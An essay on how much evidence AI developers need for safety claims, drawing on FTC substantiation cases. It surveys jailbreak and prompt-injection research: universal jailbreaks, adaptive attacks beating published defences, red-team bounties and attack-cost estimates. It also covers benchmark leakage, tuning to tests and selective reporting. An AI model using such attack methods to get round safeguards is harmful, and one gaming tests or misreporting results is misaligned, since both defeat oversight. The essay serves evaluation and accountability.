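Some safety statements report a measurement, while others draw a conclusion about whether the model is acceptable. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind descriptive and the second normative. "The model refused 99% of the requests in this test" is descriptive. "The model is safe enough to release" is normative. The paper, a proposal addressed to a leading machine learning conference, counts a research paper's claim as normative if the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion uses a result to argue for releasing a model, to place the model above or below a danger threshold, or to call its safeguards adequate.

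In a table of results, a 99% refusal rate is a measurement. If a developer puts the same figure in a launch post under the heading "Ready for schools", the developer is using it to claim that the product is safe for children. The developer then has to support that claim as well as the number, by explaining why 99% is high enough and why the test requests represent the dangers that matter in a school.

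Calling a model "safe enough" is partly a value judgment about how much risk to accept, and people who agree on every measurement may still disagree about it. But the phrase also implies facts, for example that the developer looked for the main dangers and found nothing that would alarm an informed buyer. A developer who argues that the phrase is an opinion, which the law does not test, is therefore only partly right. In the Firestone case, the judges acknowledged that the advertisement contained some puffery and still upheld the order against calling the tires safe.

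The FTC (1984) gave a useful test for vague praise in its opinion on the pain cream Aspercreme. Quoting its Pfizer decision, the agency described puffery as the kind of statement for which neither it nor consumers would expect documentation. It held that Thompson Medical's pain relief claims were not puffery, because researchers can and do measure whether painkillers work. By that test, "our most thoughtful model yet" needs no evidence. "Highly resistant to jailbreaks" probably does, because testers can measure resistance to attack and a reader would expect the developer to have done so. The word "highly" leaves the required score uncertain but does not make the claim an opinion.

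### Two trials for Aspercreme and one for pomegranate juice

The amount of evidence a safety claim needs varies from case to case. The FTC used the six factors in its substantiation policy to decide that the claims for Aspercreme needed two well-controlled clinical trials.

Aspercreme was a drug, and the FTC typically expects scientific tests for health or safety claims. Users could not judge the cream for themselves, since arthritis pain comes and goes, rubbing is soothing in itself, and people often feel better because they expect to. The FTC estimated that two trials would cost about $30,000, against annual sales of nearly $6 million and a market of more than 18 million people, so it did not expect the requirement to keep useful remedies from the public. Medical experts also generally wanted two trials.

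Danger to health was one of the agency's weaker reasons for requiring a proper test of Aspercreme. The agency thought that people who used it for minor pain, as the label directed, faced little physical risk, and that the main harm was money wasted on repeat purchases. A refusal rate may likewise need a proper test even if most failures to refuse would do little damage, because users cannot check the figure and the developer can check it at little expense.

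Thompson also offered doctors' observations and the credentials of its expert witnesses, but the FTC accepted neither as a substitute for trials. By the same reasoning, an endorsement from a respected safety researcher would not make up for missing test results.

The FTC had apparently never before required clinical trials for a claim that did not mention proof. The D.C. Circuit accepted the requirement because the agency had based it on the facts about this product and had not announced a rule for all such claims.

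The same court set a limit in the POM Wonderful case. POM sold pomegranate juice and supplements, and its advertisements implied that they treated or prevented heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The company and its owners had spent more than $35 million on research. In one study, a measure of arterial plaque fell by up to 30% among 10 patients who drank the juice, while it rose among 9 who did not. Two larger trials, with 73 and 289 people, then found no significant difference between the juice and a placebo. POM kept advertising the 30% figure without mentioning the larger trials.

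POM also reported results selectively within a single study on erectile dysfunction. It publicised the result of a one-question measure, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and left out the result of the only validated questionnaire, which showed no meaningful improvement. An AI developer would be doing much the same if it graded its model's answers in two ways and published only the more favourable refusal rate.

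POM described some of its studies as "promising" or "preliminary". The FTC decided that these words did not correct the overall impression, and that boasting about research spending made the evidence sound more settled than it was. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed the result for POM. For the same reason, a developer should be careful about advertising thousands of hours of safety testing without saying what the testers found.

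The D.C. Circuit agreed with the FTC that POM needed at least one randomised controlled trial, in which chance decides who gets the product and who gets something else for comparison. Experts had testified that only such a trial could show that the juice caused the benefit. But the FTC had also ordered POM to have two of these trials before making any disease claim, and the judges reduced this to one. They noted that the FTC's experts had wanted two trials for heart disease but only one for the other conditions. The blanket requirement violated the First Amendment, though the FTC may still require two trials where it can show they are needed.

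For AI, this is a reason not to require a fixed number of evaluations. A regulator that demanded two outside studies for every safety claim would repeat the FTC's mistake. Requiring the test to match the claim would be easier to defend. For example, a developer that claims its model resists expert attackers could be asked to test it against expert attackers.

### The six factors applied to four safety claims

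The four claims below concern the same product, a general-purpose model whose safety ordinary users cannot easily check. That factor alone is a reason to prefer formal tests to general impressions. The other factors, such as the harm a false claim would cause and the cost of the evidence, vary by claim.

#### "Refuses 99% of ordinary harmful requests"

The claim gives a specific figure, which the FTC named in its Aspercreme opinion as one type of claim that needs strong evidence. Small errors in the figure also matter. If the true rate is 95% rather than the claimed 99%, the model gives five times as many harmful answers as the developer said. Many of those answers may repeat what a search engine would find, so the harm from a typical failure is moderate.

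Testing a model costs little compared with a drug trial. Sending requests is cheap, and most of the expense is in writing varied requests and checking the grades. Experts also agree fairly well on what a careful tester should keep. For a claim that a model refuses 94% of harmful requests on a standard test, Vishwarupe and colleagues say to keep the requests, the judging method, the scoring rules and the exact model version. One well-designed test of the released product should be enough if it covers the same subjects as the claim.

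#### "Highly resistant to jailbreaks"

People who write jailbreaks adapt their wording to the developer's defences, unlike people who make ordinary harmful requests. A high refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests is therefore weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks. A false claim of jailbreak resistance also has worse consequences than a false claim about refusing ordinary requests, because someone who finds a working jailbreak can post it online for thousands of others to copy.

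Good evidence costs more here because the developer must pay skilled people to spend days or weeks attacking the model. For a large developer, that expense is still small compared with sales, as the two trials were for Thompson. A start-up would find it harder to afford, but it could publish what it tested without calling the model "highly resistant".

Experts have not agreed on a standard test or on how low the attack success rate must be. The developer should at least have testers attack the released safeguards, adjusting their methods as they go, and state what kind of attacker the testers represented. If the testers find nothing in two weeks, the result supports the claim that people with their skills would fail given that much time, but it does not show that a better-funded team would.

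#### "Safer than competing models"

Tests of one model, however good, cannot support a comparison with "competing models." Firestone had the same problem when it advertised an advantage over regular tires in general after comparing its tire with another Firestone tire. Because the claim covers competing models in general, the developer needs results for the current versions of its main rivals.

The tests must also be alike. Vishwarupe and colleagues warn that comparisons of attack success rates often rest on unlike measurements. A developer could not fairly compare its own model, tested with filters, to a rival's model tested without them, or rely on the different figures that each company published. The measured difference between the models must also be larger than the margin of error.

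"Safer" is harder to measure than "refuses more often", because one model might be better at declining requests about fraud and worse at responding to users who talk about self-harm. *American Home Products*, a 1982 case about non-prescription painkillers, is a precedent for such broad comparisons. A federal appeals court upheld an order requiring the maker to support unequivocal claims of superior effectiveness or freedom from side effects with two well-controlled studies, or to disclose that there was a substantial question about whether the claims were true. A developer with mixed results could similarly disclose them, or limit its claim to the kinds of harm on which its model did better.

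A false comparison harms customers who choose the wrong model and rivals who lose sales. Testing is affordable if the rivals sell access to their models. The factors therefore point to side-by-side tests for each main kind of harm.

#### "Does not provide meaningful help with a biological weapon"

If this claim is false, people could die in large numbers, so it needs the strongest evidence of the four. It is also the hardest to test, because nobody can ethically let volunteers try to build a weapon. Developers have to substitute safer tasks, which may not measure what matters. For example, a model's score on a biology quiz does not show how much it would help someone in a laboratory. Shaheen and colleagues describe a similar objection in the Lane Labs case, where the FTC's experts complained that bone density studies could not directly show that a supplement prevented fractures.

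"Help" is also a causal claim, about what people can do with the model that they could not do with textbooks and the internet alone. The reasoning in the POM case suggests testing it with a randomized comparison between people who have the model and people who do not. But finding no difference does not show that none exists, since a study with a dozen people in each group could easily miss a dangerous effect. The developer must therefore first say how much help it would count as meaningful, then run a study large enough to detect that much.

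If a developer admits that the underlying model could help but claims that its safeguards prevent this, it also needs evidence about jailbreaks, because anyone who gets past the safeguards gets the help.

Some models would not need such an expensive study. The FTC accepted that government panels had approved a few painkillers without two trials, for reasons such as doctors already understanding how the drugs worked. A small model that cannot answer elementary biology questions could reasonably be an exception too. For a capable model, Vishwarupe and colleagues ask for the test protocol, the danger threshold and the reasons for choosing that threshold. They would not let a developer claim in a research paper that its model is below the threshold if the developer cannot show outsiders the evidence, even in confidence.

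### Whether a high standard suppresses useful information

If the standard is too high, developers may withhold results that would help people choose a safer model. The judges in the POM case took this concern seriously. They imagined a large, perfectly run trial that experts considered conclusive, and observed that the two-trial rule would have kept the company from telling consumers about it without a misleading disclaimer.

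Companies still argue about how much evidence a product claim needs. In 2023 the FTC sent almost 700 marketing companies a notice warning that they could face civil penalties for unsupported product claims, citing the Thompson and POM decisions among its precedents. CHPA, a trade association for consumer health products, argued in its *Petition for withdrawal of notice of penalty offenses* (2023) that the notice imposed an unlawful standard on the industry. Shaheen and colleagues sensibly argue that a strict standard does little harm when a claim is almost certainly false, such as a promise of weight loss while watching television, but may suppress useful information when some companies could truthfully make the claim. Most safety claims about AI models are ones that some companies could truthfully make.

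A company that can't afford the evidence for a strong claim can always make a weaker one. When POM complained about the cost of trials, the D.C. Circuit replied that the company could do this and clearly disclose the limits of its research. Similarly, a developer with one modest test can publish the result, as long as it doesn't present that result as a general fact about its model. Readers lose little, since they never had good reason to believe the general claim.

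This answer works well for refusal rates, because the narrow claim fits in one or two sentences and the extra testing is cheap. It works less well for biological weapons, where the evidence is expensive, some details are dangerous to publish, and a heavily qualified statement may tell the public very little. As a result, some true and reassuring claims will probably go unmade. That is a real loss, but a false assurance about biological weapons could lead customers and governments to drop precautions they need.

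The table below gives the minimum evidence that would support each claim as worded. These minimums follow from the cases and the six factors, but neither the FTC nor a court has adopted them for AI models.

| Claim | Least evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| "Declined 990 of 1,000 requests in our test" | Full records of that test, including the number of base requests, the grading rules and the model version |
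| "Refuses 99% of harmful requests" | One well-designed test of the released product, with varied requests across the subjects and languages that readers would assume, checked grades and a suitably small error margin |
| "Highly resistant to jailbreaks" | Sustained attacks on the released safeguards by skilled people who adapt their methods, with a low success rate and a clear description of the attacker |
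| "Safer than competing models" | The same tests, under the same conditions, on current versions of the main rivals, with a clear lead on each main kind of harm |
| "Does not provide meaningful help with a biological weapon" | For a capable model, a defined threshold for meaningful help, a controlled comparison large enough to detect it, expert review, and jailbreak tests if the claim depends on safeguards |
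| "Safe enough to release" | A stated standard of acceptable risk, reasons for choosing it, and test results for each main danger |
| "Our most thoughtful model yet" | None, unless the surrounding text turns it into a factual promise |

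## Choosing the attacker a jailbreak claim is tested against

The claim that a model is "resistant to jailbreaks" can't be judged true or false until someone specifies the attacker. In November 2026, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When they used one short jailbreak, the same for every request, the model gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*).

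A developer needs to choose its threat model before testing and include the important parts in the claim, because readers will otherwise make their own assumptions about the attacker.

### What the threat model has to settle

How well a model resists jailbreaks can depend heavily on the attacker's goal. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, searched the leading models of four companies for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as reusable methods that get harmful help with at least 75% of the requests on a subject. Their 360 requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They estimated that an attacker would spend about $102 to find a universal jailbreak for chemical threats in Grok 4.5. They found none for biological threats and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,200. Any single statement about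 how well Grok 4.5 resists jailbreaks would therefore be badly wrong about either chemical or biological threats.

The result of a jailbreak test also depends on the attacker's skill. The FAR.AI team built 1,000 jailbreaks by combining mostly public techniques at random. One experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, designed 500 more for the team from the same techniques. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks (6.3%) were universal for at least one subject, compared with 385 of the expert's (77%). For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%.

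Attackers with little skill can jailbreak some models. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), FAR.AI reported that low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A public jailbreak written for the previous version also worked unchanged. Results like these are enough to rule out a claim that the model is resistant, so its developer does not need to test that claim against elite attackers.

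The developer must also decide how much the attacker knows about the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked MELON, a defence for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). MELON is designed to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. An automated search succeeded 76% of the time when given no information about how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when given full details from the published paper and the code.

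Security researchers have assumed since the nineteenth century that the attacker knows the design of the system. The assumption is sensible for AI products because developers publish papers about their safeguards and attackers can learn a lot by experimenting. If the testers worked without this knowledge, anyone making the claim should disclose that.

An attacker's access ranges from seeing only the model's answers to complete control of a copy. Nasr and colleagues also describe a middle level, at which the attacker sees the scores the model calculates for possible outputs. Customers of a commercial chat service usually see only answers. Anyone can download an open model and change it, so a test of the developer's own chat app is very weak evidence about what people can do with a downloaded copy.

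Two attackers with the same time and money can use them very differently. In the FAR.AI study, the $102 estimate for Grok 4.5 assumes an attacker who tries each jailbreak on a few requests and drops the unpromising ones. An attacker who tested all the same jailbreaks in full on the same model would spend about $719.

Finally, the developer has to say what counts as a failure. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon needs a jailbreak that keeps working across many questions, so it is reasonable to test for universal jailbreaks. But a fraudster or a stalker may need only one answer. A developer that counts only universal jailbreaks as failures could therefore describe weapons risks fairly and still mislead readers about fraud.

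### The effect of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. A single attempt fails 99% of the time. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. For a success rate of *p* and *k* attempts, the formula is:

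chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, at 1% per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

A developer that tested its model with only one attempt per request could report that the model withstood 99% of attacks, even though an attacker who kept trying would almost certainly get through.

In 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan and its partners held a large public competition to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which just over 60,000, or about 3.3%, succeeded. Zou and colleagues then built a standard test from the results and ran it on 19 models (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, 2025). Nearly all of the agents broke most of the rules under test within 10 to 100 attempts. The 3.3% success rate alone would have suggested much safer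 agents, although the test gave its attackers an advantage by reusing attacks from the competition.

The formula is easy to misuse because requests differ in difficulty. Take the test behind the 99% refusal rate, and suppose again that all 10 failures came from one of the 50 base requests. Suppose also that the model always refuses the other 49, and that each of a request's 20 wordings counts as an attempt. The average success rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 100 attempts at each request would get answers to about 63% of the 50 requests. This is a large overestimate, since the attacker would get an answer to only one of them, or 2%. The formula also greatly underestimates the chance of success for someone who wants that particular answer. It gives 2% within two attempts, when the true chance is about 75%.

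Attempts are rarely independent either. People learn from refusals, which makes their later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula assumes. But repeating a failed attack may produce the same refusal, and a developer may ban the account before the hundredth attempt.

Measuring the result of many attempts is more reliable than calculating it from one. Timm and colleagues did this even for requests with no jailbreak. They sent each request ten times to imitate a user who keeps asking, and counted the model as compliant if any answer was harmful.

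OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results for repeated attacks. In one test, a model passes only if it withstands every attack up to a given number. In another, Gray Swan estimated how often at least one of 15 prompt injections would work in a scenario. The figure was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own prompt injection test, Astra withstood 99.79% of individual attempts. The two tests used different attacks, so the number of attempts does not explain the whole gap. Still, a customer could learn little from the 99.79% figure alone about the risk from an attacker who tries 15 times.

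### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

In a fixed test, testers prepare a list of attacks and run the same list whatever the model does. In an adaptive attack, they use their knowledge of the defence to design or adjust their attacks. Many developers of defences have relied on fixed tests, which require few resources and are easy to repeat.

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-examined 12 published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They attacked each defence with methods that improved in response to results, such as an automated search that rewrote its best attempts. They also checked by hand that the attacks the grader marked as successful had actually worked.

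For most of the defences, the attack success rate rose above 90%. Two defences that rely on carefully arranged instructions had let through as few as 1% of fixed attacks, but the adaptive search beat both more than 95% of the time. The developers of another system, trained to resist attacks, had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the search reached 96%. Three of the four filters the group tested failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

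Fixed tests can be misleading because developers can prepare for known attacks without making a system secure in general. If a developer trains a model on the same kinds of attack that appear in the test, a low attack success rate may show only that the training worked on those attacks, and real attackers will try others.

The group also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who found weaknesses that the automated search missed. On a selected set of defences and scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the people, since only one of them had to succeed each time. But a developer that uses only automated attackers should not claim that its model resists human experts.

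The study shows that a low score on a fixed test cannot support a claim about adaptive attackers. It does not show that commercial AI products fail 90% of the time. Most of the 12 defences were research proposals against prompt injection, and the group tested each one separately, whereas companies usually combine several. The attackers also had plenty of computing power, because the aim was to find out whether anyone could break a defence rather than what resources that would take.

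*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) reported a similar pattern in two commercial models. The researchers ran four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successes came from attacks that adapted over many rounds.

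Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for either model. The two studies' findings are compatible because the FAR.AI team used only fixed attacks and looked for reusable methods, while the other researchers also used adaptive attacks and counted success on individual requests. A developer could quote either study accurately, but readers would get a very different impression depending on which one was quoted.

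Fixed tests can also exaggerate how much a new model has improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the model's release, reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The post does not describe the attacker. OpenAI explains in the system card that it built a fixed set of jailbreaks, including cybersecurity ones, by having other models attack earlier GPT models, so lower scores for those earlier models are to be expected. If the tests in the post came from the same process, part of the improvement may reflect the use of attacks chosen because they worked on older models.

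Half of the attacks in that fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra could not score well just by learning the patterns in one attacker's prompts. OpenAI also ran a test in which attackers responded to Astra's answers over several turns. A claim about resistance to new attacks should rest on that test.

Fixed tests remain useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned. The security company Penligent reports that one attack on GPT-5.6 had a success rate of 10% before OpenAI added protections and 0% afterwards. This supports a claim that OpenAI fixed that weakness, but it isn't evidence about attacks that nobody has tried.

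### Three tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested one type of defence against three kinds of attacker, and each test supports a different claim. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the defence, which uses classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons.

Anthropic's automated test of its classifiers used 10,000 computer-written jailbreak attempts. The success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. This is good evidence that the classifiers block most attacks of the kinds tested. The test doesn't cover a person who sees a refusal, works out what caused it and tries again.

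Anthropic also ran a private bounty programme, offering up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to all ten of its prohibited questions. About 180 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to find one, and none succeeded. This result supports a much stronger claim about resistance to motivated people who adapt their methods. But the classifiers they attacked were an early version, which refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic could not have used the result to advertise a later version.

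In February 2025 the company opened an improved version to the public for about a week and challenged participants to jailbreak it on eight questions in turn. More than 300 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four succeeded on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The bounty and the public challenge involved similar amounts of effort but had opposite results, so no one could have predicted the outcomes from the hours alone. The classifier version, the questions and the people all differed, and any of these could explain why the public succeeded. A developer that quotes a total number of hours should therefore also describe the task and the testers.

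Anthropic used a similar bounty method for the next version. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), red-teamers could attack the system through its API and had to find one strategy that worked on eight prohibited questions. An answer counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of an answer from a model without safeguards. This rule excludes answers that break the rules but contain little of use. It also excludes attackers who get 40% of the dangerous detail, and readers would want to know about them.

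The same paper counts effort sensibly. To estimate the number of attacks, the researchers left out people whose requests the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less, since these people may have been using their access for something else. Counting someone who used the free access to write essays would have overstated the evidence that the safeguards were strong.

### Expert hours and the cost of an attack

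The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in this time between two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the institute's Davies put the times at 10 minutes and 7 hours. This is a large improvement, though the institute's experts still broke every system they tested.

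Davies also found that a model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to jailbreaks. Differences in ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A developer therefore can't support a jailbreak claim by showing that its new model is more capable than the old one.

In 2026 the institute tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Its experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in tasks where the model acts over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports* says that the experts took six hours to find it and that a configuration problem then prevented them from checking OpenAI's fix.

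Six hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a bored teenager, but not for a criminal gang. The six-hour figure is also one team's result, and another team might have needed one hour or sixty. A developer claiming that its model resists experts for a given time should have several teams attack it separately and report the shortest time as well as the average.

FAR.AI measures attackers' effort in dollars on a public leaderboard, which it launched in July 2026 and plans to update as companies release new models. It estimates that someone with its tools would spend an average of $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported with 95% confidence that finding one would cost at least $14,200, if one exists.

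To calculate that minimum, Timm and colleagues estimated how common universal jailbreaks could be among their candidates, given that the search had found none. They then calculated the average cost of finding one if they were that common. On the same assumptions, about one attacker in ten would succeed for a tenth of that cost. The estimate leaves out the attacker's own time and all adaptive attacks, which the team did not test because of their cost.

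These figures depend heavily on how they are calculated. In its launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI said that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 on its weakest subject for $24, but the lowest figure in the technical report's more elaborate estimate is $102. The $24 figure probably comes from dividing FAR.AI's spending on that subject by the number of jailbreaks it found, which makes each one look cheap when many are near-copies. Both figures put Grok 4.5 far below the two strongest models, but a developer that advertised a cost of attack would need to explain how it calculated that cost.

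Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard for safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found jailbreak from a defined set can reliably make it give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI chose attacks that developers can already stop with publicly described defences, so a company whose model fails has little excuse. FAR.AI states that passing does not make a model secure.

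The standard is useful because it gives developers a claim they can test and others can check. "Meets version 1.0 of FAR.AI's minimum standard" means that a model passed a test using a known set of fixed attacks on named subjects. Calling the model "highly resistant to jailbreaks" because it passed would be misleading, since the test leaves out adaptive attacks and most kinds of everyday harm.

### Claims that later attacks do not disprove

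A sceptic could object that no claim of jailbreak resistance can be honest, because someone will eventually break the model. There is a lot of evidence for this view. Nasr and colleagues write that tests can never prove a defence robust, only fail to break it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the institute tested can still be bypassed in some way. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so work that once took experts many hours may become routine.

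The objection is right about "cannot be jailbroken", and about "highly resistant" if readers take it to describe a permanent property. It does not apply to a statement about what particular attackers achieved with a stated amount of effort. Manufacturers of safes have long made claims of this kind. A common American rating means that a safe withstood skilled testers with ordinary tools for 15 minutes of working time, and a burglar who opens the safe in an hour does not disprove it. Similarly, if experts fail to break a model in 400 hours in October, that finding remains true even if somebody succeeds in December.

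The December jailbreak does affect what the developer may keep advertising, because customers read an old test result as a guide to what will happen when they use the product. If attackers no more skilled than the original testers can now break the model quickly, the developer should fix the weakness and test again, or stop using the claim. The claim should also include the date of the test, so that customers can see how old the result is.

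A developer could deliberately choose weak attackers and then accurately report that its model resisted them. Readers therefore need some reason to think the testers were good enough to find a jailbreak if there was one. The best reason is that the same people broke another system using the same methods and the same amount of time. FAR.AI's failure to break Claude Fable 5 is more informative because FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 with its toolkit.

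A large testing effort is not enough on its own to substantiate a claim that a model resists jailbreaks. According to Penligent, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a powerful type of AI chip to run automated attacks on GPT-5.6. A customer would still need to know what weaknesses the attacks found and how many remained at release.

Suppose the developer that calls its model "highly resistant to jailbreaks" now hires eight professional red-teamers, who first show that they can break an older version of its product. After they have attacked the current one, the developer could write:

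> In October, eight professional red-teamers spent 400 hours attacking our chat app through ordinary paid accounts. They knew how its safeguards work and changed their methods as they went. In about 9,000 attempts, they found no reusable jailbreak, meaning one that gets detailed help with at least 15 of our 20 prohibited requests about fraud and malware. They did get detailed help with 6 of the 20 requests.

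The last sentence is essential because one detailed answer can be enough for fraud. Without that sentence, a bank might conclude that the testers got nothing. The claim covers only fraud and malware, so the developer could not use it to reassure a school about self-harm.

A launch post needs a shorter statement, such as "Eight professional attackers found no reusable jailbreak for fraud or malware in 400 hours, but got help with 6 of 20 requests." If the testers had found a reusable jailbreak after 30 hours, the developer could have reported that instead. A small shop worried about opportunists might find 30 hours reassuring, but a bank that expects organised criminals probably would not.

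## Choosing the test requests and grading the answers

Once a developer has decided which attacker to test against, it has to choose the test requests and decide which answers count as failures. Either choice can change the result substantially. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, disguised harmful requests from two public collections with the same nine kinds of jailbreak and sent them to the same model. According to one grader, the model failed to refuse 58.1% of the requests from one collection and 42.8% of those from the other. Part of this gap arose because the collections covered different mixes of subjects, and the 11.4 points that remained after adjusting for this could be due to chance.

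### What the requests have to represent

A refusal rate is an average, so it depends on the mix of requests. Suppose a model refuses every request about weapons and 80% of requests about drugs. A test with 95 weapons requests and 5 drug requests gives a refusal rate of 99%, while a test with 50 of each gives 90%. A developer that claims to refuse "99% of harmful requests" should therefore list the subjects it tested, with the number of requests and the refusal rate for each.

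Construct validity is how well a test score serves as evidence about the quality in question, such as harmlessness. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. Most of the papers that introduced these benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of the definitions were contested. The team gives harmlessness as an example of a contested idea. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, while 27.0% included items partly because they were easy to obtain. Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

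The review covered papers from leading conferences up to 2024, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment. It left out tests that companies build for their own use, so it can't show that the refusal tests in system cards have the same faults. But it shows that a developer can't justify a test just by saying it was published at a respected conference.

### Where the requests come from

Requests from real use show what people ask for and how they phrase it. A random sample of them could support a claim about ordinary use, but developers often select difficult requests instead. OpenAI built its main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra around conversations like those its existing models had not handled well, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses and comparing a new model with an old one, but customers can't use them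 to estimate how often the product will fail.

Experts can write requests that are too rare or specialised to turn up in a sample of ordinary use. A toxicologist, for example, knows which questions about a poison would matter to a murderer. The model's answers to these requests can support claims only about the dangers the experts listed. They also can't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often users would make such requests.

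Machine-generated variants are the easiest way to enlarge a test. The developer that claims a 99% refusal rate used 50 base requests in 20 wordings each, which is a reasonable way to check whether small changes in phrasing stop the model from refusing. Bean and colleagues recommend testing such variations because language models are sensitive to them. But the extra wordings don't cover new subjects. With the same 1,000 tests, the developer could have used 500 base requests in two wordings each and learned much more about how the model handles harmful requests in general.

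Public benchmarks let outsiders repeat a test and try it on other models, but some of their "harmful" requests are harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 requests that an earlier study had written to violate AI companies' usage policies. One of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, the researchers judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two would clearly comply with it, and the other seven were borderline. The earlier study had presented a success rate of over 80% on these requests as a sign that jailbreaks could defeat an explicit ban.

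A developer that used those requests would lose marks when its model answered helpfully and gain them when the model refused for no good reason. People who know the policy should check every request before the test, whatever its source. A developer can then combine several sources, provided it reports each source's results separately.

### Leaked and saturated tests

If test requests get into a model's training data, the model may learn to refuse those requests without getting better at refusing others. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen even when developers act in good faith. A developer can also tune its model to a popular benchmark without training on the requests, by keeping whichever changes improve the score.

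Outsiders usually can't tell how many test requests have leaked into a model's training data. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 transparency index in which no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and found that no detection method catches every kind of leak. A search for exact matches, for example, can miss a reworded request. They recommend that anyone who reports finding no leak should say which method they used and what data they could see.

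A better check is to write new requests of the same kind and see whether the score falls. Scale AI did this for a well-known set of school maths problems, as Ulurmak and Kurban describe. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while some of the leading ones did about as well as before. A safety developer could do the same with requests it has kept private. It should keep all 20 wordings of a base request out of training, since training on one wording partly exposes the model to the other 19. However, outsiders can't easily inspect a private test.

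A test can also become saturated, meaning that the leading models all score too well for it to distinguish between them. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks highly saturated. OpenAI introduced harder tests because its earlier ones had become relatively saturated, and it has dropped two older prompt injection tests for the same reason. A 99% refusal rate on a saturated test can still show that a model meets a basic standard, but it is poor evidence that the model is better than its rivals.

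Replacing old tests makes it harder to follow progress over time. OpenAI says readers should generally not compare its latest scores with those in earlier system cards, because its policies, graders and requests have changed. Anthropic also updated its tracking and surveillance tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new kinds of misuse. To claim improvement, a developer should run the old model on the new test, as OpenAI does, instead of copying the old model's score from its system card.

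### Languages, long conversations and ambiguous requests

The 99% claim isn't limited to particular languages, so the developer needs test requests in every language in which it sells the product. Translating an English test only partly solves this. Ulurmak and Kurban cite research showing that whether a safety test is valid can depend on the country as well as the language. For example, a scam that imitates an American tax office is a poor test for users in Indonesia.

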